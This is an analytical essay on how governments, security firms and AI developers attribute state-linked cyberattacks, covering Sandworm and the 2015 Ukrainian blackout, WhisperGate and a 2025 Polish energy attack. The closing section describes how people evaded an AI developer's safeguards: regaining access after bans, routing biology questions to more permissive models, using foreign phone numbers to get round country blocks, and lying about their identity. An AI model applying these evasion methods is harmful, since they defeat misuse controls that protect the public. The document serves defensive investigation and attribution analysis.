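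At that point it wasn't clear that hackers had caused the outage. SC Media's *Russian hackers blamed for power outages in western Ukraine* said that squirrels were a bigger threat to power grids, and suggested that Ukrainian administrators might be blaming hackers for badly maintained equipment. The SBU turned out to be right about the hackers. But Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists, and its security service would probably have suspected Russia even without good evidence, so its accusation is weak evidence that Russia was responsible.

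Ukraine's energy ministry set up a commission to investigate and declined to blame anyone until it had finished, The Moscow Times reported. The ministry announced the findings on 12 February 2016. According to *Ukraine sees Russian hand in cyber attacks on power grid* (Polityuk, 2016), one of the power companies had told the ministry that the attackers connected to its network from addresses belonging to a Russian internet provider. The ministry also said that the attackers had made phone calls from inside Russia, but it did not directly accuse the Russian government.

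This was sensible, because anyone can rent or break into a server in Russia. It isn't even clear that a Russian address is evidence of GRU involvement, since US prosecutors later alleged that Unit 74455 routinely used servers and accounts from companies in other countries to hide that it was in Russia.

### Washington holds back

In February 2016 the US Deputy Secretary of Energy, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, blamed Russia at a briefing for power industry executives. Her accusation became public only because an official familiar with the presentation told CNN, whose story UNIAN relayed in *US official blames Russia for power grid attack in Ukraine*. She had shown the executives video of a Ukrainian control room's screens during the attack. The video is good evidence of how the attackers opened the breakers, but it can't show who was moving the cursor. Sherwood-Randall may have had other evidence,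 since her spokeswoman would not discuss the "highly sensitive information" in the presentation.

Other officials at the briefing did not go as far, and senior intelligence and security officials told CNN that the evidence was not conclusive. One administration official told the *New York Times* that the Ukrainians "could be right" but that the attackers had gone to some lengths to hide their tracks, according to WORLD's *Cyberattack in Ukraine exposes U.S. power grid vulnerabilities*.

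The leaks from the briefing did not reliably reflect the investigation. CNN's sources said the hackers had attacked six power companies at once. In its alert of 25 February, ICS-CERT reported that three power companies had suffered outages and that intruders had broken into three other organisations, some outside the energy sector, without disrupting operations.

On 20 July 2021, US officials updated that alert to blame "Russian nation-state cyber actors". They did not mention the GRU or Unit 74455, although a US grand jury had named both nine months earlier.

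### Britain names the GRU, then the unit

The first of the British statements, *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* (2018), came on 4 October 2018. It listed twelve names that the UK government associated with the GRU, including Sandworm, Voodoo Bear and "BlackEnergy Actors". The list also included Fancy Bear and APT28, two names for a different group of hackers. The statement therefore connected Sandworm to an agency with several hacking teams, but did not identify which part of the agency Sandworm was.

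The British government's statement blamed the GRU for attacks including the BadRabbit ransomware of 2017 and the hack of the US Democratic National Committee, and repeated an earlier accusation over NotPetya. It did not mention the 2015 grid attack. A reader who already believed that the "BlackEnergy Actors" had attacked the grid could conclude that the GRU was responsible, but the British government had not said so publicly.

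Britain published no evidence, but it showed how it had moved from a technical judgement to a political one. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, assessed with high confidence that the GRU was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers then judged that the Kremlin was responsible, based on that assessment and "the broader context", which they did not explain.

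On the same day, the Netherlands disclosed much more tangible evidence about a different operation. Dutch officials said they had caught four GRU officers trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from the hotel next door, as Reuters reported in *Britain says Russian military intelligence behind host of global cyber attacks*. This was strong evidence that the GRU hacked foreign organisations, but it did not directly show who had cut the power in Ukraine. A later version of the EU sanctions list, reproduced by Eurlexa (2024), links the OPCW attempt to Sandworm by naming Evgenii Serebriakov, who was sanctioned over the attempt, as Sandworm's leader since spring 2022.

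On 20 February 2020, Britain accused Unit 74455 of the grid attack in the background notes to *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* (2020), a statement mainly about the defacement of Georgian websites the previous October. The UK government said that Sandworm was a programme run by the GRU's Main Centre of Special Technologies, also known by its field post number, 74455. It listed four earlier attacks by the unit, starting with the grid attack in December 2015. The notes gave a probability of at least 95 per cent that the GRU was responsible for the Georgian attacks, but no specific probability for the grid attack.

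The UK government gave that figure eight months later, in *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020). It said that the NCSC had high confidence that Unit 74455 was almost certainly behind a longer list of attacks, including the blackout, and defined "almost certainly" as 95 per cent or more. Few governments are this precise, but readers still could not check the figure because Britain had again published no evidence for it.

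The two 2020 statements are also inconsistent. In February 2020, British officials called the Georgian operation the GRU's first significant disruptive cyberattack since late 2017. That October, they blamed the same unit for sabotaging computers at the Winter Olympics in February 2018. Outsiders can't tell whether officials had not yet reached that conclusion when they made the first statement or had not yet chosen to publish it. The same uncertainty applies to Britain's silence in 2018 about the grid attack.

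### The EU sanctions of July 2020

On 30 July 2020 the EU used its cyber sanctions for the first time, against six people and three organisations, including Unit 74455. CCDCOE's *Si vis cyber pacem, para sanctiones* lists the operations behind the sanctions as the OPCW attempt, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, and an espionage campaign called Cloud Hopper. The blackout isn't on that list, but The Moscow Times (2020) reported that the EU had also accused GRU agents of attacking Ukraine's power grid in the winters of 2015 and 2016.

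The grid attack seems to have been a secondary reason for the EU sanctions. NotPetya damaged companies inside the EU, while the blackout affected only Ukraine. EU rules allowed sanctions in both cases, since the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, referred to attacks that threatened member states and to attacks with "a significant effect against third states". Britain's October summary of responses to each attack mentioned the EU sanctions under NotPetya but not under the blackout.

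Unlike the British statements, the sanctions froze assets and banned travel, but they did not come with much more evidence. The entries for people give personal details and a short statement of what each is supposed to have done. On EUR-Lex, the entry for Alexey Minin, one of the men accused in the OPCW case, includes his Russian passport number, which helps a bank or border guard identify him. For Unit 74455, The Moscow Times' account gives an address on Kirova Street, which doesn't help anyone judge whether the unit attacked the grid.

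### What the indictment alleges about 2015

A federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 on 15 October 2020, and the US Department of Justice announced the charges four days later. The indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), runs to 50 pages and contains far more detail than any of the other accusations, but only two of its 87 numbered paragraphs concern the 2015 attack.

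In those two paragraphs, prosecutors allege that "the Conspirators" emailed infected files to IT staff and system administrators at the three companies from late spring 2015. The rest of their account, from the stolen passwords to the use of KillDisk, was mostly public by the spring of 2016. The main difference is that prosecutors state as fact that BlackEnergy supplied the passwords, which ICS-CERT had only suspected. They don't explain why they are certain.

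The paragraphs do not connect any of the six officers by name to the attack. The closest link is to Pavel Frolov, who prosecutors allege worked on the version of KillDisk that damaged Ukraine's finance ministry and treasury in December 2016. They allege that this version was very similar to the one from the grid attack, but not that he wrote the earlier version.

The department's press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), is less precise, attributing components of "KillDisk" in general to Frolov. It also claims that KillDisk caused a blackout. The indictment does not include that claim, and E-ISAC had shown in 2016 that KillDisk could not have caused one.

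The grid attack is also a minor part of the charges. Five of the seven counts concern NotPetya's damage to a hospital group in Pennsylvania or the theft of passwords before the Winter Olympics. The blackout appears only in the two conspiracy counts, alongside several other operations. A jury could therefore convict all six officers without deciding who attacked the Ukrainian power companies.

A jury is unlikely to hear the case, since Russia does not extradite its citizens. A grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's side and decides whether there is enough evidence to bring charges, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Justice Department noted that the charges were "merely accusations" and that the defendants were presumed innocent. The indictment is a detailed allegation, and nobody has cross-examined the government's witnesses or inspected its evidence in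 court.

### Facts that could not have come from the victims

The indictment is still a useful guide to what evidence investigators had. For example, Frolov's version of KillDisk could draw a mask from the television series *Mr. Robot* on the victim's screen. An analyst with a sample could work out from the code how the program drew the mask, but not that a GRU officer called Frolov had designed it, so prosecutors must have believed they had another source for that.

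Many of the allegations are of this kind. The table lists some, with possible sources in the last column. Those sources are inferences, because prosecutors did not say where they got the information.

| Allegation | Date | Possible sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the GRU call the unit's building in Khimki, near Moscow, "the Tower" | None given | An informant, intercepted messages |
| Detistov held the rank of captain, and Pliskin led a development team until about June 2018 | None given for Detistov | Personnel records, an informant, intercepted messages |
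| Kovalev tested a way of sending fake file-sharing emails, hours before the group used it on a French political party | April 2017 | An email provider's records, access to his computer |
| Andrienko, Pliskin and Frolov studied the Ukrainian accounting program that later spread NotPetya | From April 2017 | Search or website records tied to known accounts, access to their computers |
| Andrienko, Pliskin and others celebrated the NotPetya attack | June 2017 | Intercepted messages, someone who was present |
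| Members of the group logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of the Olympic attack | February 2018 | Monitoring of the server, a website's connection records |

Some details imply that investigators could see inside the attackers' own accounts. In November 2017 the group sent an email to 29 addresses connected with the Olympics, and the recipients could have given investigators copies. But prosecutors also allege that the senders then deleted the message, which the recipients could not have known. Someone had also recorded the login in Moscow, or later obtained a record of it. The login took place at 2.23 p.m. local time, 41 minutes after the attackers started wiping computers at one of the Games' suppliers.

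The press release hints at where such information came from. The department thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, as well as British intelligence and the authorities in Ukraine, Georgia, South Korea and New Zealand, and said that some companies had disabled numerous accounts. Email and social media companies can see when someone created an account, where they logged in from and often what they wrote. An AI developer investigating misuse of its model starts with the same kind of record. Such records can tie several operations to one account, but investigators need other evidence to identify the officer who used it, and further evidence to learn that officer's rank.

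All the dated allegations in the table are from 2017 or later. The indictment includes no similar search history, deleted email or celebration for the December 2015 blackout. Prosecutors may have had such evidence and left it out, but their published case that Unit 74455 carried out NotPetya and the Olympic attack is considerably more detailed than their case that it attacked the grid. The 2015 accusation depends heavily on links between the earlier and later tools, which ESET had largely established without access to secret intelligence.

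### Secret evidence and shared conclusions

Russian officials did not comment on the accusations of January 2016, according to Global Voices. After the British statement of February 2020, the Russian foreign ministry denied involvement in the attacks on Georgia, as Guardian.ge reported in *UK says Russia's GRU behind massive Georgia cyber-attack*. These responses are almost useless as evidence either way, because a government that had ordered the attacks would deny it or keep quiet, and an innocent one might do the same.

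A more serious objection is that the accusers asked outsiders to trust them. If an intelligence agency has misread an intercepted message or believed a dishonest informant, outsiders cannot find the mistake. The accusing governments were also Russia's opponents and had a political interest in blaming it. Someone who doesn't already trust British or American intelligence has little reason to be persuaded by the phrase "almost certainly".

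Several governments and private firms reached the same conclusion, which strengthens the attribution only to the extent that they reached it separately. Britain's minimum of 95 per cent is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1. If British and American analysts both started from even odds and each found independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, their combined evidence would give odds of 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, a probability of 99.7 per cent. If the Americans had relied only on the British evidence, the odds would still be 19 to 1.

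The governments worked together. Prosecutors thanked British intelligence for its help with the indictment, and Britain published its own accusations on the day the charges became public. Britain also said it had worked with international partners on the EU sanctions. Australia joined the accusations of October 2018, according to DW's *UK, Australia blame Russia for global cyberattacks* (2018). In *Attribution of malicious cyber activity in Georgia by Russian Military Intelligence* (2020), the Australian government said it had blamed the GRU for the attacks on Georgia "in consultation with our partners and allies". The EU's unanimous decision shows that every member state accepted the case, but not that each one investigated it.

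The governments' agreement has some value even though they cooperated. Britain and the United States may each have had their own sources, and an ally reviewing another's evidence can notice mistakes. But the public can't tell how many separate bodies of evidence there were, so it would be wrong to treat each government's attribution as independent evidence.

The private firms iSIGHT and ESET were more independent of the governments, but they had only connected the attacks to one group, without attributing them to a government. The link from that group to Unit 74455 came mostly from governments. Google and Cisco may also have had evidence for this link, but because they helped with the American investigation, their agreement with its result would not be independent confirmation.

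It is reasonable to believe that Sandworm is Unit 74455. Officials in Kyiv and Washington declined to blame the Russian government in early 2016, when doing so would have been easy, which suggests that they did not accuse Russia automatically. The indictment also contains names, photographs, ranks and dates, and a government that invents such details risks embarrassment if journalists or defectors expose them as false. The unit very likely carried out the 2015 attack too, but the published evidence for this is less direct.

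### What the delay cost and what it bought

The table counts the days from the attack on 23 December 2015.

| Date | Days | Who spoke | Whom they blamed for the 2015 attack | Evidence made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 30 December 2015 | 7 | SBU | "Russian special services" | Malware and phone calls, with no link to Russia |
| 7 January 2016 | 15 | iSIGHT | Sandworm | Malware links, plus unnamed sources |
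| February 2016 | About 50 | US Deputy Secretary of Energy | Russia, at a closed briefing | None |
| 12 February 2016 | 51 | Ukrainian energy ministry | Nobody directly | Russian internet provider and phone calls |
| 4 October 2018 | 1,016 | UK government | Nobody, but it called Sandworm part of the GRU | None |
| 20 February 2020 | 1,520 | UK government | Unit 74455 | None |
| 30 July 2020 | 1,681 | EU | The GRU | Short statement of reasons |
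| 15 October 2020 | 1,758 | US grand jury | Unit 74455 | Detailed allegations without the underlying evidence |
| 20 July 2021 | 2,036 | US alert, updated | "Russian nation-state cyber actors" | None |

Lack of evidence explains only part of the delay. The British government publicly tied Sandworm to the GRU 1,016 days after the blackout, but waited another 504 days before accusing the GRU of causing it. In the United States, the Pittsburgh prosecutor said in October 2020 that the team had been working on the case for more than two years. A separate 2018 indictment had charged Kovalev over the 2016 US elections, so American investigators had identified at least one of the six officers by then.

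In the meantime, Sandworm caused a second blackout on day 360, released NotPetya on day 552 and attacked the Winter Olympics on day 779. According to the indictment, NotPetya alone cost three of its victims nearly a billion dollars. There is little sign that an earlier accusation would have prevented this damage. The attacks on Georgia came a year after Britain had named Sandworm as part of the GRU. EU officials have since accused the group of attacking Ukrainian government agencies after Russia's full-scale invasion, which began long after the sanctions and the indictment. A more certain consequence of the delay is that the EU took four and a half years to impose cyber sanctions for the first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout.

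In return, the governments got a much stronger case. By 2020 they could draw on code links between the attacks and on account records from 2017 and 2018, when the group was targeting elections and the Olympics through American email services. Prosecutors also had NotPetya victims in Pennsylvania. Most of the individual counts depend on those victims or on the Olympic ones, and a case about the Ukrainian blackout alone would have included neither group.

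The delay probably also made it safer to reveal details. When an accusation includes the minute of a login, the GRU learns that somebody could see that server. This would have been a valuable warning in February 2018, but by October 2020 the login was 32 months old and the unit had had plenty of time to move to other machines.

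## Two later attacks on which investigators disagreed

By 2022 Sandworm had such a long record of destructive attacks that it was an obvious suspect in any data-wiping attack in Ukraine or break-in at a power company in the region. Analysts suspected it of the WhisperGate attack on the Ukrainian government in January 2022 and of an attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025. Governments later blamed WhisperGate on another GRU unit and the Polish attack on the FSB, a separate Russian intelligence service.

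### WhisperGate's many labels

On 13 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers defaced Ukrainian government websites and used wipers, programs that destroy data, against government agencies. They posed as Polish hackers and left messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) calls this a false flag, and none of the security companies it discusses were deceived by it.

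The companies disagreed about which group was responsible. Microsoft gave the attackers a provisional label, DEV-0586. Six days after the attack, CrowdStrike wrote that the wipers were reminiscent of NotPetya, which it attributed to Voodoo Bear, its name for Sandworm. In March 2022 a CrowdStrike executive told a committee of the US House of Representatives about a separate Russian group, Ember Bear, which is now best known for WhisperGate. In February 2023 ESET attributed WhisperGate and other wiper attacks on Ukraine to Sandworm "with varying degrees of confidence". Later that year Microsoft renamed DEV-0586 Cadet Blizzard and described it as a distinct group within the GRU.

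These opinions, which Adamov and Carlsson present as conflicting, differed less than the list of names suggests. CrowdStrike had compared two programs, which is not the same as saying that one group wrote both. Microsoft had created a new cluster and deferred the question of who was behind it. ESET did blame Sandworm, as did Adamov and Carlsson in their earlier research on the 2022 wipers, because the attackers' techniques were similar.

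Some of the technical evidence pointing to Ember Bear was stronger than the rest. The WhisperGate attackers downloaded malware they had stored on Discord, a chat service, as Ember Bear did when it attacked Ukraine's energy sector on 1 February 2022. Anyone can put files on Discord, so this is weak evidence. SaintBot, a less common program for installing other malware, is stronger evidence because it was found at one of the web addresses connected with WhisperGate. Adamov and Carlsson write that both Ember Bear and a group called Saint Bear used SaintBot, although elsewhere they treat the two names as aliases. Either way, the presence of SaintBot is evidence against Sandworm being responsible.

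Prosecutors linked the attack to a military unit two years and eight months later. On 5 September 2024, a US court in Maryland unsealed an indictment of five officers of GRU Unit 29155 and a Russian civilian, Amin Stigal. The unit was better known for sabotage and assassination, including the attempt to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, so an analyst working only from past cyberattacks would have had little reason to suspect it.

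### What classifiers and ChatGPT made of the evidence

Adamov and Carlsson tested whether software could have identified the right group from the technical evidence. They collected indicators of compromise, tactics and techniques for ten groups they list as Russian and state-sponsored, and used them to train eight classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Given the evidence from WhisperGate, five classifiers identified Sandworm as the most likely group and three identified Ember Bear.

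| Classifier | Ember Bear | Sandworm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 35% | 22% |
| Decision tree | 37% | 31% |
| Random forest | 31% | 39% |
| AdaBoost | 0% | 94% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0% | 90% |
| Radial support vector machine | 6% | 69% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 92% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0% | 92% |

Each percentage is probably the share of the evidence that a classifier assigned to a group, not the chance that the group carried out the attack. Every unrounded figure is a multiple of 1/49, which suggests that each classifier sorted 49 pieces of evidence one at a time. On that reading, the neural network assigned 45 of the 49 to Sandworm.

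A count like this weights every clue equally. PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, has a likelihood ratio close to 1 because many groups use it, so it should barely affect the result. SaintBot, the rare program that best distinguishes the suspects, should affect it a lot. If each is one item in 49, a few dozen common techniques can outweigh SaintBot. Sandworm's long public record may have made this worse, because a classifier that has seen more examples from one group tends to assign ambiguous items to it.

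Adamov and Carlsson also gave the evidence to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and asked for the five most likely groups with a percentage for each. ChatGPT ranked Sandworm first at 80 per cent, gave four other groups 55 to 70 per cent, and left out Ember Bear. The percentages add up to 330, so they cannot be the probabilities that each group was the one responsible. ChatGPT also treated Sandworm and APT28 as the same group.

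The file did not name any threat group, but it included the name WhisperGate. ChatGPT's justification included the claim that others had tied WhisperGate to Sandworm, so its answer may have repeated an old attribution from its training data instead of being based on the evidence.

The researchers then added intelligence reports about Ember Bear to the conversation and asked again. They call this fine-tuning, but they did not retrain the model. Ember Bear now came first at 85 per cent, with Sandworm at 75. ChatGPT's new answer began with a reference to "the additional information that the data is associated with" Ember Bear, so it had treated the reports as a statement of who was responsible. The answer also included two malware families, GraphSteel and GrimPlant, that were not in the first. They probably came from the added reports, in which case ChatGPT was mixing Ember Bear's past activity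 with the evidence from the attack.

Adamov and Carlsson conclude that both methods correctly attributed WhisperGate to Ember Bear "with various probabilities". This conclusion is generous, because most of the classifiers got it wrong and ChatGPT succeeded only after reading about Ember Bear. A fairer test would remove the malware's name, supply equally detailed reports on all ten groups and cover many attacks. Such a test would also be needed to find out whether today's models, which are much stronger than GPT-4o, do better.

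### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency response teams.

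The attackers entered the farms' networks through internet-facing firewalls that did not require a second login factor. They then used default passwords to reach the controllers that connect each farm to its grid operator, and uploaded corrupted firmware or deleted the controllers' files. This made recovery harder, as it had in Ukraine in 2015, but this time nobody lost power. The farms kept generating electricity, although the operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

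At the large heat and power plant, the attackers ran a wiper called DynoWiper. Security software stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. At the manufacturing company, they used another wiper, LazyWiper.

The attackers also hit a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, but investigators did not disclose this attack until August 2026. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but customers did not lose heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way, and the plant's staff first blamed a contractor. The attackers had got in from a wind farm through a private mobile network that both sites used. Before leaving, they reset the equipment at the wind farm and wrecked the controller that had given them access. A router at the wind farm kept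 some logs despite the reset, which helped CERT Polska reconstruct the attackers' route. CERT Polska did not attribute this attack to any group.

### Malware against infrastructure

ESET and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, blamed Sandworm or a group that overlaps with it. Dragos set out its view in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. CERT Polska traced the attackers' servers and routers to a different group.

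| Investigator | Main evidence | Group named | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESET | Similar wipers, deployment method and choice of target | Sandworm, for the wiper only | Medium |
| Dragos | Its own incident response work | ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm | Moderate |
| CERT Polska | Servers, routers and the traffic between them | Static Tundra | None stated |

ESET compared DynoWiper with ZOV, a wiper it had found at a Ukrainian financial institution in November 2025 and attributed to Sandworm with high confidence. Both programs skipped certain folders and overwrote only parts of large files to save time. The attackers also spread both wipers through Group Policy, the Windows feature administrators use to manage every computer on a network. The scripts they used for this did much the same job, but ESET found no strong similarity in the code.

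This evidence is weaker than what ESET had in 2018, when it compared Exaramel with Industroyer and found closely matching code for six commands. Any programmer in a hurry might overwrite only part of a large file, and Group Policy is a convenient way for any intruder with administrator rights to reach a whole network. ESET added that Sandworm often attacks energy companies and had spied on Polish ones before, and that it knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. These are good reasons to suspect Sandworm, but they are based on its reputation rather than on the attack itself.

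ESET also listed reasons to doubt that Sandworm was responsible. The group had usually acted covertly in Poland or disguised its wipers as ransomware, and ESET could not see how the attackers had first got in. Dragos may have had better evidence from its work on the incident, but outsiders can't judge it because the company's intelligence report, *ELECTRUM*, leaves out all details of that work.

CERT Polska found that the attackers had worked through hacked servers and Cisco routers. It used commercial records of internet traffic to find more hacked devices with almost identical characteristics. The way these devices communicated largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had published about Static Tundra, a group also known as Berserk Bear and Dragonfly. Static Tundra had previously shown interest in energy companies and was able to attack industrial devices, but nobody had publicly linked it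 to a destructive attack before.

CERT Polska also examined the malware and saw some of the same similarities to Sandworm's tools, but judged the similarity "too low" to attribute DynoWiper to an existing family of wipers. It said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

The location of a server was of little use here. The attackers sent traffic out of the large plant through a server that belonged to a children's programming school in Vladivostok, and ESET thought they had probably hacked it. CERT Polska relied on a pattern across many devices, which is harder to produce by accident. Another group could have imitated the pattern after Cisco and the FBI published it, or two groups could have shared the devices, but either takes more effort than copying a method of spreading malware.

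The two attributions are compatible if Static Tundra broke in and Sandworm supplied the wiper. ESET raised the possibility of such a handover, and had seen another group, UAC-0099, pass Ukrainian targets to Sandworm in 2025. However, CERT Polska found Static Tundra's infrastructure at every stage, from the first access to the deployment of the wiper and the damage to a server's disks. If Sandworm took over, it must have kept using Static Tundra's infrastructure. The simpler explanation is that Static Tundra carried out the whole operation, and the infrastructure is better evidence than the wiper.

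### Did an AI model write LazyWiper?

CERT Polska judged that a large language model had probably written much of LazyWiper, the script used against the manufacturing company. It gave three signs, all from the function that overwrites files:

- The function's structure, style and indentation differed from the rest of the script.
- It contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write.
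- It overwrote about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but did so in a way that was slower than overwriting the whole file.

The comments are the most persuasive sign, because a change of style could also mean that someone pasted in another person's code, and human programmers often write slow code. All the signs concern one function, whereas CERT Polska's conclusion covers most of the script. If that function stands out because a model wrote it, the rest of the script needs another explanation.

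CERT Polska concluded that LazyWiper had no distinctive features that could help with attribution. This made little difference to the dispute over Sandworm, which was about DynoWiper. CERT Polska did not suggest that an AI model had written DynoWiper, and it noted that the author had left out a space in the folder name "Program Files (x86)", apparently by mistake.

### Which service did governments blame?

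CERT Polska had named a group of hackers, Static Tundra, but not a government agency. On the day the report came out, Vicens (2026) wrote in the news article *Polish officials blame Russian domestic spy agency for Dec 29 cyberattacks* that it pointed to hackers from the FSB, because Western analysts already connected Static Tundra with that service.

On 13 July 2026, 196 days after the attack, Britain and the EU's member states blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, whereas Britain had taken 1,520 days to accuse Unit 74455 of the 2015 blackout. Holyrood reported that the British government listed Static Tundra as another name for Centre 16, so its conclusion matched CERT Polska's. According to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*, Vladimir Putin had called European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless the month before.

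The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* gives no evidence for the accusation and no level of confidence. The governments may have had secret intelligence or relied mostly on CERT Polska. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), to which Dragos contributed, still listed both the FSB and GRU attributions when MITRE last updated it on 31 July.

### Why the state was easier to identify than the service

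Investigators agreed that Russia was behind both attacks. They also agreed that the GRU carried out WhisperGate, but not on which unit, and they disagreed on which intelligence service attacked Poland. Investigators can agree on the state but not the service partly because the probability that a state was responsible includes the probabilities for all its services, acting alone or together. Suppose an analyst gives a 60 per cent chance that the FSB attacked Poland alone, 10 per cent that the GRU did, 20 per cent that they worked together and 10 per cent that it was someone else. The chance that Russia was responsible is 90 per cent. If the analyst moves 30 points from the FSB to the GRU because of new evidence, the GRU becomes the main suspect, but the chance that Russia was responsible is still 90 per cent.

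However, this agreement on Russia is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. If Static Tundra carried out the Polish attack alone, DynoWiper's resemblance to Sandworm's tools was probably a coincidence or a sign of habits that many attackers share. An analyst who accepts CERT Polska's conclusion therefore can't give ESET's malware comparison full weight as separate evidence against Russia. Adamov and Carlsson's classifiers could not test whether the state responsible was Russia, because the researchers had listed all the candidate groups as Russian.

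A government can summon the Russian ambassador or publicly condemn an attack without knowing which service ordered it, but it needs a more specific attribution to sanction individual officers. In January 2025 the EU sanctioned three officers of Unit 29155 over attacks on Estonia, as EUbusiness' *EU adds GRU officers to Russia sanctions for Estonia cyberattacks* (2025) reported. That December it sanctioned members of the unit and of Cadet Blizzard for attacks on targets that included Ukrainian government bodies, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats* (2025). If the EU had relied on ESET's attribution of WhisperGate, it might have punished Sandworm's officers for another unit's operation.

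The sanctions of July 2026 show that accusing an agency may not lead to sanctions on its officers. *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), blames the FSB for sabotaging Polish power plants, but the only sanctioned intelligence officers it mentions are from the GRU. The British announcement also names GRU leaders and no FSB officers. The governments may not have known which FSB officers were responsible, or may have preferred not to reveal that they did.

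A reorganisation can also make a unit's name out of date. In its sanctions entry for Ivan Kasyanenko, a GRU general, the Council of the EU (2026) said that the GRU's special operations service had absorbed parts of Unit 29155. Officials who want to sanction whoever commanded the unit during WhisperGate therefore need to know who held the post in January 2022.

Even if Unit 29155 was behind WhisperGate, prosecutors would still have to prove what each defendant did. The United States has offered up to 10 million dollars for information leading to Amin Stigal, the civilian charged over the attack. As Adamov and Carlsson recount, the news outlet The Insider reported in 2025 that it was his father, Timur, who had carried out the GRU's campaigns. The report drew on logs from an unprotected GRU server.

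## What AI developers can see and how they name a state-linked group

Investigators in Ukraine and Poland started with wiped computers and tried to trace the attackers. An AI company can start instead with developer telemetry, its own records of how the attacker used its model. These records often cover the preparation of an attack much better than its effects.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is probably the fullest public account of how a developer uses such records. Anthropic makes the Claude models and gives each actor it catches misusing them a label beginning with GTG, for Generative Threat Group. The report came out on 10 September, ten months after Anthropic's disputed report on GTG-1002, and covers hacking, propaganda, surveillance and weapons research that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases that don't involve hacking are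 also useful here because they draw on the same kinds of record and sometimes show more clearly how Anthropic identified someone.

### From alert to published name

An investigation usually starts with an automated alert or a tip. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus. The work was meant for a military research institute, so analysts looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. In another case, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, passed on a tip about Kenya after it noticed offenders returning to its platform.

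Analysts then look for the operator's other accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic linked a second group of accounts to a Chinese surveillance operation because the two groups shared infrastructure. Accounts linked this way are much like one of Unit 42's activity clusters. Linked accounts can also be evidence against a state's involvement. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian team designing armed drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. It concluded that the team were freelancers, not a state entity.

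Analysts who read the sessions can learn what the operators wanted and sometimes who they were. They can also compare the tools, servers and targets with what security companies have published or will share privately. Anthropic says it bans the accounts and, where appropriate, shares its findings with authorities and other companies.

A ban doesn't always end the activity or the investigation. The people behind the chikungunya platform regained access within days of being banned and were soon using subscriptions under new identities. By watching what they did next, Anthropic learned, among other things, that they had built a system to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

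Finally, the developer decides what to publish. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries in its biology cases because the users were working scientists and it was not accusing them of intending harm. Like a government, a company may know who was responsible even when it names nobody.

### What the records can show about identity

**Registration.** Users give an email address and perhaps a phone number when they open an account, but these details are easy to fake. Three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on Iran, and a bird flu researcher in another country Anthropic doesn't serve used a private email service with an automatically generated username. Such details are more useful for linking accounts than for identifying their owner, since someone who opens dozens of accounts may register each one the same way.

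The bank card used to pay for an account can lead to a named person, and a card is harder to get than an email address. But the services that resell access to Claude open accounts with fake or stolen cards, so the named person may be a victim of card theft.

**Connection.** An IP address can show where a user is connecting from, but many operators hide behind VPNs or rented servers. Anthropic found that two of three linked Chinese surveillance cases shared an exit point on a commercial VPN. On its own, that is weak evidence of a link, because many unrelated customers may use the same exit point. A shared connection can also mislead analysts about how many people are using an account. For example, an account used to draft a grant application for research on the smallpox family of viruses was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. An analyst who treated them as one actor would have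 inferred a research programme that did not exist.

People often reveal who they are in their prompts. The Iranian propagandists hid their connections but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles. One of the people compiling dossiers on religious leaders said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Others lie to get help, such as a user drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon who claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic thought this user was connected with a Chinese defence manufacturer.

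A developer can also see clues to an operator's identity that are hidden from the victims. In GTG-14010, an operator who did not know Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria with messages in the local dialect. The messages reached recipients in fluent Arabic, but Anthropic could see that the operator's instructions were in Chinese.

**Uploaded files.** Some files are hard for outsiders to get. An Iranian unit gave Claude the source code of a surveillance case-management system called Arman to build a web interface for it, which is good evidence that the unit had access to the system. Official letterheads are less reliable evidence. The propagandist in the Central African Republic used original design files to forge government documents, and someone who looked only at those files might have mistaken him or her for a local official.

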